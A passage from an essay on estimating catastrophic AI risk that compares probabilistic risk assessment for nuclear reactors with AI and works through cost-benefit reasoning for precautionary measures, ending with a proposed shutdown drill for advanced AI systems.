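Reciprocal scoring therefore measures how well someone predicts careful opinion. It helps expose lazy or eccentric forecasts, but if all the experts share a false belief about AI, it rewards them for that belief. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) still argue for using it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They accept that the gains may be small and limited to plans for the next one to five years, but argue that even these gains would save a very large number of lives on average.

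### How engineers assess a reactor that has never melted

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of accidents that a new reactor design has never had. For Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, the estimated chance of core damage was about 1 in 4 million per year of operation. That estimate covers accidents that begin inside the plant while it is producing power, and leaves out earthquakes, fires and floods. Confirming the estimate from experience alone would take more than 12 million years of operation without core damage, by the rule of three.

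The engineers get their figure from probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into smaller failures and combines their probabilities. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to do this on a large scale for a complex system. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 100 years, and each of two backup pumps fails to start one time in 1,000. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing all cooling is

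0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in 100 million per year.

If a single fault, such as a power cut, also disables both pumps one time in 10,000, the chance rises to about 1 in a million. The estimate depends heavily on whether the engineers have thought of that fault.

Engineers who assess nuclear reactor risk have advantages over anyone assessing AI. Pumps and valves fail often enough to leave records, and a pump works the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Reactor cores have also melted, including at Three Mile Island in 1979, so engineers can compare their assumptions with real accidents.

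Nuclear power also has stronger institutions for reviewing risk assessments than AI does. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* notes that the American regulator, the NRC, required an applicant to assess the risks of its particular design before the NRC would certify it. A committee of outside experts then met to examine the assessment by Westinghouse, the AP1000's designer. The NRC's goal is to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, while reviewers of AI companies' risk reports have no such agreed figure.

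*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that the classical method assumes people can largely identify in advance the ways a system may fail. A version adapted for AI therefore begins with a search for hazards, sorted by the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do and the areas of life it could affect. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adds that the assessment must cover effects on society as well as technical failures.

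Estimating the probability of each step separately is useful even if many of the probabilities are guesses, because it shows which step people disagree about. It can't make the final figure as credible as a risk estimate for a nuclear reactor, and even a long list of hazards may omit the one that matters.

### Acting on a sign that nobody can fully test

A decision-maker doesn't always need to know how often the sign precedes a disaster, which is the missing half of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as a safety measure that halves its probability. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of disaster is above 0.2% (0.002 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 1). In the earlier table, the probability after the sign appears is between 2.2% and 67%, so the measure is worthwhile throughout that range.

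This is the best case for precaution, but the starting estimate of 10% and the size of the possible loss justified the measure regardless of the sign. Even when the sign didn't appear, the probability was at least 1.2%, which was high enough to make the measure worth taking.

One objection is that the same reasoning would justify any alarm. If a measure would halve the risk of extinction, and someone counts extinction as a million times worse than the measure's cost, then a 1 in 500,000 chance of extinction is enough to justify it. Almost anyone could claim a probability that high for almost any supposed danger, even a new spreadsheet program. The reasoning can also support opposite policies. A ban on AI research might prevent a disaster, or it might delay a vaccine against a deadly pandemic, and someone could assign a tiny, untested probability to either outcome.

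Karnofsky accepts part of this objection. He notes that many people think their own cause has enormous stakes and that most of them must be wrong. He gives a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important in history, but thinks a reasonable starting figure, before looking at AI in detail, is about 1 in 1,000. Getting from 1 in 1,000 to 15–30% requires evidence roughly 200 to 400 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. A sign whose link to the disaster is a guess isn't evidence that strong, and neither is the size of the stakes.

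A decision-maker can therefore require stronger evidence for an alarm when responding to it would cost more. A measure that costs a tenth as much as the disaster and halves its probability is worthwhile only if that probability would otherwise be above 20%. Whether it is depends on the unknown row of the table, so the forecaster should have to show that the intermediate steps have survived tests. For a cheap measure, an honest count of false alarms and a plausible chain of steps may be enough.

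Deliberately pessimistic inputs are a poor substitute for such tests. A cautious doctor assessing Casey might have assumed the highest false-alarm rate that fitted the record. Winkler and colleagues point out that this would have cut her estimated chance of having the disorder from 5.3% to 1.8%, which could have made treatment seem less urgent. They recommend reporting the full range of uncertainty and being "candid" rather than conservative.

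The most useful response to a partly tested sign is often to gather better evidence, as Casey's follow-up tests did. If an AI system passes the paper-writing test in December 2028, a government could require its developer to practise shutting down copies of it in a sealed network before giving it more computing power. This requirement would cost far less than a ban and could end on a fixed date. It would also show whether people can stop the system under those conditions, which can't be learned from its research papers.
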